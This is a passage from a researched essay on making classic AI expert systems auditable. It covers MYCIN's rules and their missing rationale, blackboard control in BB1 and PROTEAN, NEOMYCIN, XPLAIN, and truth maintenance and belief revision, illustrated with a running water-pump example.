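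Conditions that look alike in a MYCIN rule can serve different purposes. Rule 535, which links alcoholism to certain bacteria, requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition stops the program from asking about alcoholism in children. If an editor deleted it because age has no bearing on the medical argument, MYCIN would diagnose adults as before but would start asking whether young children are alcoholics.

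### An order without a reason

The authors had unrecorded reasons for the order of conditions inside a rule, but often had no reason for the order of the rules themselves. MYCIN collected the rules that could settle a goal and tried them in numeric order. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. For example, MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543.

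One of Clancey's sample consultations shows this effect. MYCIN asks about alcohol, which is relevant to pneumococcus, then asks three questions relevant to a different bacterium, and then returns to pneumococcus to ask whether the patient has had their spleen removed. Someone who assumed that MYCIN was following a diagnostician's plan would look for a medical reason for this order, but there wasn't one. The trace doesn't show whether anyone chose the order of the questions.

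The arbitrary order did less harm in MYCIN than poor scheduling did in Hearsay-II. Most of MYCIN's conclusions were uncertain, so it tried all the rules for a goal and combined their evidence instead of stopping at the first success. For most rules, the order therefore changed the sequence of questions but not the diagnosis. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter from the project's history, describes trying every rule as an advantage because the experts who supplied rules didn't have to think about ordering.

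The chapter concedes that MYCIN's questions often seemed unfocused. Doctors complained, for instance, that MYCIN did not ask about the site and timing of a culture as soon as the culture came up. The team had MYCIN ask a set of questions immediately in such cases, which meant it sometimes asked for facts that no rule would use.

The order in which rules ran was usually harmless, but some rules revised a tentative conclusion and had to run after all the others. For example, if a culture was more than two days old and no other rule had settled whether the organism needed oxygen to grow, one rule concluded that it might. The interpreter handled such rules separately.

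Exhaustive search therefore gives an auditor fewer control decisions to examine. It was practical in MYCIN because a consultation involved a limited set of rules and a doctor willing to wait. Hearsay-II had too many pending tasks to run them all.

### Strategic, structural and support knowledge

Clancey sorts what MYCIN left out into three kinds of knowledge.

| Kind | What it is | What it would add to rule 543 |
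|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A plan for the order in which to pursue goals and hypotheses | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structural | Classifications that connect such a plan to the medical facts | Steroids are one of the things that make a patient a compromised host, and the three bacteria are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis |
| Support | The justification for the step from conditions to conclusion | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria normally found in the body can cause an infection |

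MYCIN's rules lacked support, meaning the rationale for each rule, and this matters most in unusual cases. One rule states that a patient under eight should not receive tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that as a newcomer in 1975 he understood every word of this rule but not why it was correct. Tetracycline builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child. An auditor who has only the rule can confirm that MYCIN followed it, but can't tell whether it should have been followed in a given case.

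Adding the missing support is hard because an explanation can always go one level deeper. The account of tetracycline, for example, soon reaches the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey found that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches an idea they already accept, such as that blackened teeth are undesirable. But a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students learned to picture bacteria eating glucose to remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain points to bacterial meningitis. Research discredited that account, but low glucose remained a useful sign.

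Clancey wrote a small program to see how much support he could supply for the 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard course of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. After the program set aside conditions that only established the context or screened out pointless questions, the vast majority of rules had only one condition left to explain. Much of the missing knowledge could therefore be recovered, but the reader still had to know how an organism gets from the lungs to the brain.

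The certainty factors also need justification. According to Clancey, those in the causal rules generally mix probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, because they also reflect how important it is to consider an organism when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for E. coli in rule 543 could be high because E. coli is common in such patients or because missing it would be dangerous. Counting patients, the kind of check HWIM's ratings allowed, would therefore not settle whether the 0.4 is correct.

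These gaps made the rules hard to change for anyone who hadn't written them. Rule 500 distinguishes types of meningitis by the protein level in the same fluid, using five ranges and 18 certainty factors. The expert behind it could summarise it in a sentence: a level below 40 suggests a virus, and one above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A doctor who wanted to adjust one of those factors would have only the table to work from.

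The meaning of a term in the rules could also change. "Significance", a property of the organisms found in a culture, came to cover both evidence of infection and evidence that the sample was uncontaminated. When Clancey reorganised the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the conditions were for.

Clancey had helped to build MYCIN, and he didn't measure how well anyone audited it. But the gaps are in what the program contained, so readers can check them against the printed rules. He also looked at six other programs, including Hearsay-II and NEOMYCIN, and found that none represented support knowledge.

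### Choosing the drugs

For a time, MYCIN's explanations covered its diagnoses but not its choice of drugs. The program had to find the best drug for each likely organism while prescribing as few drugs as possible. The team found this procedure hard to express as rules, so they wrote it as ordinary LISP code, which MYCIN could not explain in the same way. They patched the code as special cases came up. Clancey writes in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that the team began to lose track of how a change would affect the output, and that the logic became "too confusing to explain easily".

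Clancey rewrote the procedure in three steps:

1. Rank the possible drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices.
2. Propose combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first-choice and one second-choice drug, and so on.
3. Reject any combination that misses a likely organism, includes two drugs of the same class or is unsafe for this patient. The first to pass becomes the advice.

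MYCIN recorded each decision for or against a drug. When a doctor asked why it hadn't suggested penicillin for a staphylococcus, its explanation was that penicillin was a standard treatment but the organism was not definitely sensitive to it. A doctor could also enter a different prescription for the program to test and compare with its own.

Most of this procedure was still an algorithm, with rules only for ranking and testing, but it could explain why it chose one option over another, which auditors often want to know. This was possible because Clancey had arranged the decisions in a simple sequence and had the program record each of them. Putting knowledge into rules was evidently not the only way to make it explainable. The task was also unusually convenient, with fewer than 50 drugs, fewer than 25 possible reasons and one basic question. According to Clancey, the unsolved problems included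 justifying the medical heuristics and the initial ranking of the drugs. The team supplied written notes with references for these.

### Clancey's second thoughts

MYCIN's developers began to write down the missing support as more experts joined the project, adding fields to each rule for its author, references to the medical literature and a free-text justification. In the 1993 notes, however, Clancey withdraws part of the argument for doing this. He had thought of support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but now calls it a *design rationale* and argues that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. A useful rationale would describe what was wrong with the previous version of the rule, given how people had used it.

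His earlier study contained some evidence for this view. When he asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Doctors reconstruct the justification for such a rule because someone asks for it.

He gives another reason to be cautious about making everything explicit. A programmer could replace the advice to ask general questions before specific ones with the conditions that justify it, such as that the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need to know how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it would fail to apply the advice in other situations where it would help.

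Clancey's retraction doesn't change what MYCIN could and couldn't answer, and he writes that the division into strategy, structure and support "holds up". It does affect what an auditor can do with a justification once someone has supplied it. A doctor can test the tetracycline note's claim about teeth against medical evidence and weigh it against the danger of a particular infection, though the note doesn't prove that the rule is right. This testing is necessary because a justification can be wrong even when the rule is useful, as in the glucose story. A justification would be easier to test if it also gave its date, its author and the cases that prompted it.

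The retraction makes his finding about rule order more important. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because someone entered rule 535 first. Anyone who knows medicine could invent a good reason for that order, and a program designed to reassure doctors could print that reason instead.

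## Can the choice of the next step be made readable too?

Neither Hearsay-II's blackboard nor MYCIN's rules recorded why the program did things in the order it did. From the late 1970s, several groups tried to store control knowledge like the rest of a program's knowledge, as entries or rules that people could read and edit.

### From procedures to plans

Hearsay-II's basic control mechanism gave little support for planning or pursuing subgoals. *Evolution of Blackboard Control Architectures* (Carver and Lesser, 1994) describes designs that tried to improve on this. HASP, a 1970s program that identified ships from underwater sound, used event-based control. An event is a change to the blackboard, such as a new hypothesis about the source of a noise. HASP picked an event and ran the modules its designers had assigned to events of that type. According to *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*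 (Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues), AGE, a Stanford toolkit for building blackboard programs, let developers set priorities among events. An auditor of such a program can find which event led to a step, but has to ask the developer why that event came first.

The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, from the University of Massachusetts, simulated a network of blackboard programs that tracked vehicles by their sound. These programs recorded goals as well as hypotheses, and later versions had a planner, which Durfee and Lesser describe in *Incremental Planning to Control a Blackboard-Based Problem Solver*. The planner forms a simplified view of the possible solutions and roughly predicts how important each is to develop and how much work it would take. It then plans the activities that will most efficiently settle which solution to work towards. It plans only the next few actions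 in detail, because their results may change the plan.

Unlike a list of priorities, a plan can show an auditor how a step that looks pointless on its own helps decide between two possible tracks. But the predictions of importance and effort still come from code, and a bad prediction can make the program follow the wrong track for many steps.

In *HEARSAY-III*, Balzer, Erman and colleagues (1980) argued that scheduling was complicated enough to need its own blackboard. In their framework, every waiting action became an entry on that blackboard, where special modules could give it a priority or put it in a queue. Hearsay-II's neglected action to extend SHAW AND MARVIN, for example, would have been an entry that anyone could look up. But Balzer and colleagues had tested the framework on only two small puzzles, and their early experience with larger programs suggested that scheduling would remain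 difficult.

### BB1's control blackboard

Barbara Hayes-Roth developed this idea furthest in BB1, a general framework for blackboard programs that Hayes-Roth's group built at Stanford in the mid-1980s. A BB1 program has one blackboard for the problem and another for control. Its cycle has three steps:

1. Carry out the chosen action, which may change either blackboard.
2. Add any newly triggered actions to the waiting list, and rate the list against the current control plan.
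3. Choose the highest-rated action that is ready to run.

An action can change the control blackboard, and so change how the program rates actions in the next cycle. The control blackboard has three levels. A *strategy* is a broad plan. A *focus* describes a kind of action to favour for now. A *heuristic*, in BB1's narrower sense, is a rule for scoring actions or for combining their scores.

The main published example is PROTEAN, a BB1 program that works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein from biochemical constraints. It fixes one piece of the protein in place, often a helix (a coiled section), and finds where the other pieces could go relative to it. This step is called *anchoring*. It then uses the constraints between two anchored pieces to narrow the possible positions of both, which is called *yoking*.

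*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth) uses eight cycles of one run to show how the control blackboard works. In that run, PROTEAN was modelling part of the lac repressor, a protein that bacteria use to switch genes off.

| Cycle | Action | Reason on the control blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Anchor helix 2 to helix 1 (rating 92) | A focus favours anchoring long, inflexible pieces |
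| 28–29 | Add two new focuses | Helix 2 has too many possible positions; a yoking action rated 196 can't run until helix 3 is anchored |
| 30 | Anchor helix 3 to helix 1 | One of the new focuses favours whatever gets helix 3 anchored |
| 31 | Switch that focus off | Its aim has been met |
| 32 | Sample the possible positions of helix 2 | The other new focus favours this |
| 33 | Switch that focus off | Its aim has been met |
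| 34 | Yoke helix 3 with helix 2 | A focus favours yoking |

At cycle 27, a bare trace would show the program choosing an action rated 92 over one rated 196, which looks like a fault. The control blackboard shows that the higher-rated action had an unmet precondition. For cycle 30, someone who asks why PROTEAN anchored helix 3 can use the blackboard to find the focus that favoured the action, then the module that wrote the focus, then the yoking action that triggered the module. An explanation program can follow the same links and continue from a focus to the strategy it serves. Hayes-Roth's original design also gives each control decision a field for its rationale, but a developer has to fill it in.

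A focus is easy to read but harder to check. One of PROTEAN's focuses specifies actions that position pieces "with strong constraints". To compare it with a proposal to anchor a particular coil, the program looks up that anchoring is a kind of positioning and that the coil is a piece it can anchor. It also has to determine how strong the constraints on the coil are, which in the published example is "moderately". Code defines what counts as "strong", and similar code defines "long" and "inflexible", so an auditor could agree with the focus as written but disagree with how the program applies it.

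### Changing one weight

Several focuses can be active at once, so a program needs a way to combine their scores. One method is a weighted sum. The program multiplies an action's score on each heuristic by that heuristic's weight and adds the results:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

In the earlier water pump example, pressure is low, the gauge may be faulty, and the program can either close the valve or test the gauge. An engineer has given the program two heuristics and scored both actions from 0 to 100.

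| Heuristic | Weight | Close the valve | Test the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer actions that limit damage | 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Prefer actions that check doubtful evidence | 2 | 20 | 95 |
| Total | | 310 | 280 |

With the second weight at 2, the program closes the valve. If the engineer raises that weight to 3, closing the valve scores 270 + 60 = 330 and testing the gauge scores 90 + 285 = 375, so the program tests the gauge first. The facts, the modules and the individual scores stay the same.

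Because all the numbers are available, an auditor can also work out how close the decision was, even without knowing why the engineer set the second weight to 2. The two totals are equal when that weight is 2.4, and a higher weight would reverse the program's choice. If the engineer says that anything from 1 to 4 is reasonable, the choice depends on which value in that range is used. Narrowing the range to 1 to 2 would remove this particular doubt, provided the engineer can defend it.

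To make the same check on PROTEAN, an auditor would need the parts of each rating as well as the total. Johnson and Hayes-Roth attribute the 196 to a preference for yoking but don't break the figure down, so a reader of the published run can't tell how much weaker that preference could be before anchoring was rated higher than yoking.

### What control reasoning costs

This planning takes time. In the first nine cycles of PROTEAN's run, only one action worked on the protein, and the other eight set up or updated the plan. In the eight cycles in the table, four actions worked on the protein and four on the plan.

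Garvey, Cornelius and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Computational Costs Versus Benefits of Control Reasoning*, varied PROTEAN's control knowledge and measured the effect on the total time it took to solve a problem, broken down into its component times. They found that control reasoning saved more time than it took. Dodhiawala and colleagues, reporting on a workshop where Garvey presented the results, call the evidence conclusive for PROTEAN.

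It probably helped that a badly chosen action in PROTEAN can require a lot of computation. Anchoring a single helix could produce more possible positions than the program could handle, and a few cycles of planning took little time compared with searching all of them. A program whose actions require little computation would gain less from planning. HARPY did better than Hearsay-II with almost no control reasoning.

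The experiment compared different control knowledge within the same framework, so it is better evidence for having a good strategy than for writing that strategy on a blackboard. A programmer could put PROTEAN's best strategy into ordinary code, which might well run faster. Garvey and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone found mistakes more easily. But PROTEAN could keep its control plan on the blackboard and still save time, which eases the concern about speed that led Hearsay-II's builders to move detail off theirs.

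### A medical strategy with no medicine in it

William Clancey responded to MYCIN's gaps by rebuilding it as NEOMYCIN, which separated the medical facts from the procedure for making a diagnosis and stored both in forms that other programs could examine. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) traces the procedure to recordings that Clancey and a colleague made of Tim Beckett, a doctor known at Stanford as a good teacher, taking students through cases. Much of Beckett's advice contained no medical terms. For example, he told students to ask a few general questions before "zeroing in" and not to leave out the important possibilities at the top.

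NEOMYCIN contains this kind of advice as *metarules*, rules about how to use the medical knowledge. They use variables instead of naming diseases or symptoms. For example, one metarule might look up the common causes of whatever disorder is under consideration, and the medical knowledge base supplies the names. The program groups its metarules into tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or comparing broad categories of disease. Each task has a condition for ending it, and a higher-level task can take back control when its own goal has been met or when there is reason to reconsider. The metarules control every question and inference, so the next step no longer depends on the order in which someone entered the medical rules.

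This let NEOMYCIN answer WHY by reporting the task behind a question, such as choosing between two competing diagnoses, and then the larger task it belonged to, instead of a single medical rule. Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, calls this strategic explanation and illustrates it with an invented exchange. A user asks why a program never considered portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver). The program replies that it had already ruled out circulatory diseases, that portal hypertension is one of them, and that its strategy is to ignore special cases once it has ruled out the general one. A doctor can then dispute either the medical classification or the strategy.

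NEOMYCIN's explanation program deliberately skipped tasks that were only about applying a rule, and mentioned tasks that changed the focus, such as from a list of hypotheses to one of them. Clancey found that this produced good explanations. For an audit, it would be safer to read the full list of active tasks, which NEOMYCIN could also display, because a fault might lie in a skipped task.

Strategy also became simpler to correct, because an engineer could edit one metarule instead of the opening conditions of some 40 MYCIN rules. But the change would affect every disease, including those for which the old strategy had worked well.

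Two of MYCIN's problems recurred at the new level. First, Clancey notes that a program needs additional knowledge about how the metarules that start tasks are ordered to explain the procedure, so the order of a list again carried meaning that was not written in the rules. Second, the reasons for the metarules were missing. Clancey published a separate discussion of the psychological, social and mathematical considerations implicit in them, and a doctor who doubted whether general questions should always come first would have had to read it to find the reasons.

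### Keeping a record of how the code came about

Clancey remarks that combining NEOMYCIN's procedure with its medical facts in advance would produce something very much like MYCIN's rules. On this view, MYCIN's developers had combined the two in their heads and written down only the result. William Swartout's XPLAIN, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1980s, combined procedure and facts automatically and kept a record of the process.

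Swartout was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. An ordinary version would contain an instruction to reduce the dose if the patient's potassium is low. XPLAIN started instead from medical facts and general principles. One fact was that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart muscle more likely to fire by itself, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. One principle was that if a finding can cause a dangerous condition that the drug also causes, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose when it is present.

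An automatic program writer started with the goal of giving digitalis safely, broke it into smaller goals, and applied the principles to the facts until it had working code. It stored every step of this derivation. When a doctor wanted to know why the finished program requested information about potassium, the explanation came from those steps. It covered the danger of digitalis poisoning, the shared effect on the heart, and the resulting cut in the dose.

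The same principle also produced a check for high calcium, which has a similar effect on the heart. If a medical fact turned out to be wrong, an engineer could correct it and regenerate the program, which would update every check that relied on that fact. If someone patched the generated code directly, the record would no longer match the program.

Swartout and colleagues later built the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which also let developers record the advantages and drawbacks of each method and which of these mattered more. The program writer could use this information when it had more than one method for reaching a goal. An auditor lacks this information when a trace shows only the chosen method.

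Chandrasekaran distinguishes between explanations that a program takes from its own records and those it concocts, which make a conclusion plausible without depending on how the program reached it. XPLAIN's explanations were of the first kind, because they came from a record of the derivation that produced the program's code. But that record showed how the program was written, and an auditor usually begins with what the program did in one case. In a recent framework called AgentSpeaX, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues argue that an explanation should account for what an agent did when it ran, not for what its design suggests it should have done. For example, Johnson and Hayes-Roth describe two PROTEAN modules for working backwards from a goal, but they had implemented only one of them. Someone who explained PROTEAN's behaviour from its design might credit it with reasoning that it could not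 do.

### What is left at the top

A general objection to all of these designs is that a weight is itself a control heuristic, and so is the rule for combining weights. If developers write those down too, the program needs another rule for applying them. Either this continues without end or it stops at something nobody has explained, such as Hearsay-II's priority calculation.

The pump example shows that the combining rule can matter as much as the weights. With the original weights of 3 and 2, the program compared total scores and closed the valve. If it had instead compared each action's lowest weighted score, on the theory that a good action shouldn't be very bad in any respect, closing the valve would have scored 40 and testing the gauge 90, so it would have tested the gauge. An auditor who approved both weights and all four scores would still need a reason to prefer one combining rule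 to the other.

BB1 deals with part of this by storing the combining rules as an entry on the control blackboard, where people can inspect them along with the focuses. It also avoids needing a series of schedulers, each controlling the one below, by putting actions that revise the control plan in the same list as actions that work on the problem and rating both in the same way. Only the code for the three-step cycle remains outside the blackboard.

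Balzer and colleagues had already given an answer that fits most of these systems. They intended the top-level scheduler to be "very simple", with most of the knowledge about scheduling in modules that write to the blackboard. If those modules put the waiting actions in a queue, the scheduler only has to take the first one, run it and repeat. The regress still ends in ordinary code, but an engineer can read that code in a few minutes. In BB1 the cycle is also the same for every application, so people only have to check it once.

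Clancey's colleague Conrad Bock rewrote NEOMYCIN's interpreter, the code that ran the metarules, as rules in a logic language, leaving only a simple loop at the top. The program became about ten times slower, and the procedure became "too obscure to read or maintain". The group went back to the original interpreter but kept the logic language for the conditions of the metarules, where it helped the explanation programs. This is only one attempt, and faster computers would solve the speed problem. The obscurity matters more, because the group found the interpreter harder to understand in its more explicit form.

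A later paper, *Blackboard scheduler control knowledge for diagnostic problem-solving*, proposes building the scheduler itself as an expert system that classifies situations. Developers could then use established methods to acquire and maintain its knowledge, which should make that knowledge easier to change. But any gaps in its rules would still limit the scheduler, and judging from MYCIN, those rules probably won't record the reasons behind them.

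So the unexplained mechanism at the top shrinks from a scheduler full of special cases to a short loop, but the unexplained judgement shrinks much less. PROTEAN's preference for control actions overrides its other preferences, and it enters the run at cycle 0 along with the first strategy. The reason is presumably that the plan should be up to date before the program does more work on the protein, but the run includes no argument for the preference or for its strength. A developer can set such values by trying them on a few test cases, as Hearsay-II's builders did, and then put them on a blackboard.

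Making the choice readable does change how people can challenge the values. If a program saves its waiting list in every cycle, with the separate scores and weights, an auditor can recalculate the choices with a different weight and find the first one that would have changed. The saved record doesn't show what would have happened after that, so the auditor has to run the program again with the new weight to find out. If the pump program had tested the gauge first, for example, it might have deleted "pressure low" and then chosen among different actions based on different facts.

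## If a stored fact is corrected, do the conclusions change?

In a plain store, the conclusions usually don't change. If the pump program's gauge test deletes "pressure low" after rule 1 has run, "leak suspected" stays in working memory and rule 2 still closes the valve.

An engineer could make the gauge test delete "leak suspected" as well. That would be a mistake if there were also water on the floor, because the water would still be good evidence of a leak. The engineer would also have to revise the test whenever someone added another rule that used the pressure.

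A more general solution is a *truth maintenance system*, a separate component that stores dependency records and uses them to work out which entries the program should currently accept. Jon Doyle developed an influential one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published it in 1979. In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the work that followed, McAllester (1990) suggests that Doyle's lasting contribution was the idea of giving this job to an independent module, more than any particular mechanism.

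### Doyle's dependency records

Whenever a rule reaches a conclusion, the program sends Doyle's system a dependency record listing the entries that the conclusion needs and any that would defeat it. The system marks each entry "in" if the program should accept it and "out" if not. An entry that is out may still be true. When "pressure low" is out, the program has no accepted reason to conclude that the pressure is low, but it has not concluded that the pressure is normal.

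For the pump, the records would be:

- "Pressure low" rests on "gauge reads low", unless "gauge faulty" is in.
- "Leak suspected" rests on "pressure low" and "pump running".

When the gauge fails its test, the correction spreads in four steps:

1. The program adds "gauge faulty", which the system marks in.
2. The record for "pressure low" no longer holds, so the system marks that entry out.
3. "Leak suspected" has lost its only support, so it goes out too.
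4. Rule 2 no longer matches, and the valve stays open.

"Gauge reads low" remains in, which is right, because the gauge does still read low.

If the system also has a floor sensor and a rule that records "leak suspected" when the floor is wet, water on the floor gives that entry a second dependency record. At step 3 the system finds that the second record still holds, so it leaves "leak suspected" in and the valve closes. This follows the principle in Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) of keeping a belief while an independent justification remains and abandoning it when the last one goes. If someone then discovers that the water came from a mop bucket, "leak suspected" goes out as well.

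The dependency records also supply much of the provenance missing from a bare list of facts. An auditor can follow them back from "leak suspected" to the gauge, or forwards from the gauge to every conclusion that relied on it.

The system keeps entries that are out, along with their records. If a technician finds that the gauge was fine and the test was wrong, the system can restore the old conclusions without rerunning any rules. But some conclusions may be missing. Suppose a third rule calls an engineer when a leak is suspected, and the suspicion was marked out just before that rule could run. The restored store will contain the suspicion but not the call to the engineer. Many programs rerun the rules to fix this, which repeats work they have already done.

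### De Kleer's assumption sets

Doyle's system maintains one set of accepted entries at a time, which is awkward for a program that has to compare several explanations. Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, ran into this problem with programs that diagnosed faulty electronic circuits, where the predictions from different components could contradict each other. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a design in which contradictory entries can stay in the store together, because each has a label listing the assumptions under which it holds.

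In the pump program, let G be the assumption that the gauge works, M that the motor sensor works, and F that the floor sensor works. "Pressure low" holds under {G} and "pump running" holds under {M}. Rule 1 infers "leak suspected" from both entries, so the system labels it with the combined set {G, M}. A wet floor adds a second set, {F}, to that label.

A label contains only the smallest sets under which the conclusion holds. If "leak suspected" holds under {F}, it also holds under {F, G}, so the system doesn't store the larger set. It also removes any set that includes a known contradiction, which de Kleer calls a *nogood*. When the gauge fails its test, {G} becomes a nogood and the system deletes every set containing G.

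| Entry | Label before the test | Label after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | {G} | none |
| Pump running | {M} | {M} |
| Leak suspected, dry floor | {G, M} | none |
| Leak suspected, wet floor | {G, M} or {F} | {F} |

The result is the same as with Doyle's system, but an auditor could have predicted it before the test. Entries that have at least one set without G would survive without the gauge, so the auditor can see what an edit would change before anyone makes it.

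Labels can also show that two lines of evidence are less independent than they look. If all three sensors report through one control box, B, the label for a leak on a wet floor becomes {G, M, B} or {F, B}. B appears in both sets, so a faulty box would remove the suspicion of a leak entirely. This works only if the engineer has recorded B as an assumption. Otherwise, the two reasons will look independent even though both rely on the box.

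De Kleer points out that the labels don't depend on the order in which the assumptions, entries and dependency records arrive. This helps an auditor, because much depended on order in the original pump program. Control heuristics still determine which rules run, and so which records exist. In Doyle's system, even a fixed set of records can allow more than one result. If the program accepts gauge A unless it accepts gauge B, and accepts B unless it accepts A, it can end up accepting either gauge. The system is designed to change as little as possible, so the answer may depend on which gauge it accepted before.

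A program can withdraw a rule much as it withdraws a reading. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any dependency record that someone might later want to retract. If the records from rule 1 include the assumption "rule 1 is sound", contradicting that assumption withdraws every conclusion that has no other support. Deleting the records directly can take far more work, because an old contradiction may have depended on them. The system would then have to restore sets of assumptions it had ruled out and recheck the labels.

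### Circular support and long labels

Rules often allow inference in both directions. A leak lowers the pressure, so an engineer might add a rule that records "pressure low" whenever a leak is suspected. After the gauge fails, a carelessly written program could keep both "leak suspected" and "pressure low", with each supported only by the other.

Both designs prevent this circular support. Doyle's system requires every accepted entry to have a chain of support that does not lead back to itself. In de Kleer's design, the set {G, M} passes from "leak suspected" back to "pressure low", whose label already contains the smaller set {G} and so does not change. Once {G} is a nogood, both labels are empty and neither entry can support the other.

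The number of possible assumption sets is a more serious problem. With *n* assumptions there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets, so twenty assumptions give 1,048,576. De Kleer still regards the method as practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because the system stores only the smallest sets, and because contradictions usually involve only a few assumptions and rule out every larger set that contains those assumptions.

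But some ordinary rules produce very long labels. For example, a rule might shut down a pumping station when all ten of its pumps have low pressure, and each pump might have two gauges, either of which is enough to establish low pressure. Each of the ten conditions then has two possible supports, so the label for the shutdown contains 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, sets. None of them is redundant, and few auditors would read them all.

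McAllester compares this design with a simpler one that works out the consequences of one chosen set of premises at a time. For rules in a suitable form, the simpler method takes time proportional to the total size of the rules, while assumption labels can take exponential time and memory. Labels can be faster when they stay short, because the program has computed the answers in advance. They also identify the smallest combinations of faults that would explain a problem. An auditor who only wants to know what happens without one gauge could run the simpler method twice, with and without that gauge.

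### Copies, modules and actions

Doyle's system can retract only entries that have been registered with it. If an alarm module copies "leak suspected" into a private variable, the alarm will keep ringing after the system retracts the entry. The same would have applied to the word-matching data that Hearsay-II's VERIFY stored privately. Stale entries in the memories of language-model agents are a recent form of the problem.

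Duplicates can also cause trouble inside the store. De Kleer warns that two versions of the same fact must share one node, the structure that holds an entry's label and dependency records. If one module writes "leak suspected" and another writes "possible leak", the system will treat them as unrelated, so an engineer who rules out the first will leave the second in place.

The records also have to be accurate. When a production rule fires, the program can automatically record the conditions that triggered it. Accurate records are harder to produce for a knowledge source containing a neural network that reads the whole blackboard. Its developer could list every entry as support, but then almost any correction would withdraw the knowledge source's conclusions. If the developer instead guessed which entries mattered, some corrections would fail to reach conclusions they should change. The truth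 maintenance system can't check whether either list is right, because it treats each entry as a symbol without a meaning.

Withdrawing "leak suspected" will not reopen a valve that has already closed. The dependency records can show which actions have lost their justification, but someone has to decide what to do about each one. Opening the valve automatically could be dangerous if a technician has started work on the pipe. The engineer should also base "valve closed" on a position sensor, not on the suspicion that led to the closure. Otherwise, when the suspicion is withdrawn, the program will no longer record the valve as closed, even though it is still shut.

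### Choosing what to give up

In the examples so far, the wrong fact was already identified, but often the program can detect only that two facts conflict. Suppose a second gauge, H, on the same pipe reads normal. Someone first has to specify that "pressure low" and "pressure normal" are incompatible, since neither design interprets the words. The system can then record {G, H} as a nogood, meaning that at least one of the gauges is wrong, but it can't determine which.

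More evidence may help. If a third gauge, K, also reads normal, {G, K} is a nogood too, so either G is faulty or both H and K are. People often assume in diagnosis that there is only one fault, and an engineer who does so will blame G. That assumption would be much less safe if the same technician had calibrated H and K on the same day.

Doyle's original system automatically traced a contradiction back to the entries it had accepted only because there was no evidence against them, and withdrew one that did not depend on any of the others. It never withdrew a plain fact. If an engineer had entered "pressure low" without the condition about a faulty gauge, and the rest of the argument also consisted of plain facts, the contradiction would have stayed in the store. The engineer therefore has to anticipate which entries might be wrong.

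*Belief revision theory* studies this choice more generally. Its standard model, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, dates from 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the central idea as giving up a belief while losing as few others as possible. There may be several ways to do this, so the model includes a function that selects the best.

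Suppose an inspector finds that there is no leak. If the program treats rule 1 as having no exceptions, it must give up at least one of "pressure low", "pump running" and the rule itself. If the engineer considers the rule safe but the two sensors equally doubtful, the best options are to drop one reading or the other. The program can then keep only what those options have in common, which means giving up both readings and retaining the rule.

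One way to choose is to rank beliefs by how much would be lost by giving them up, which is known in the theory as *epistemic entrenchment*. General laws usually rank above individual facts because they explain more. That would protect rule 1, perhaps wrongly, since a worn pump can also cause low pressure without any leak. Under the theory, a sensible ranking must meet certain conditions, such as consistency from one comparison to the next, but the engineer still has to supply the ranking. Doyle lists several grounds people use, including how recent a belief is and how authoritative its source is. These may conflict, for example when the newest reading comes from the least reliable gauge. As with BB1's weights, an auditor can read the ranking and still not know why someone chose it.

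Gärdenfors argued that keeping track of where beliefs came from takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Experiments also suggest that people rarely remember their reasons, and often keep a belief after the original evidence has been discredited. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors didn't analyze how much effort is involved. A ranking of beliefs that captured the same information would need updating whenever the program drew a new inference, probably with similar effort. For dependency records without "unless" conditions, the time needed for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. Doyle also sees no reason why a useful program should copy human memory. This seems right for audits, since a written record is more valuable if people tend to forget their reasons.

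Dependency records also handle one of the encyclopedia's examples better than the standard AGM model does. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Under a disputed AGM principle called *recovery*, restoring a belief also restores everything lost with it, so this person would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter. With dependency records, the new source supports only the claim that she had a child. The beliefs about a son and a daughter are not restored, because their only support was the novel.

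### Truth maintenance in working tools

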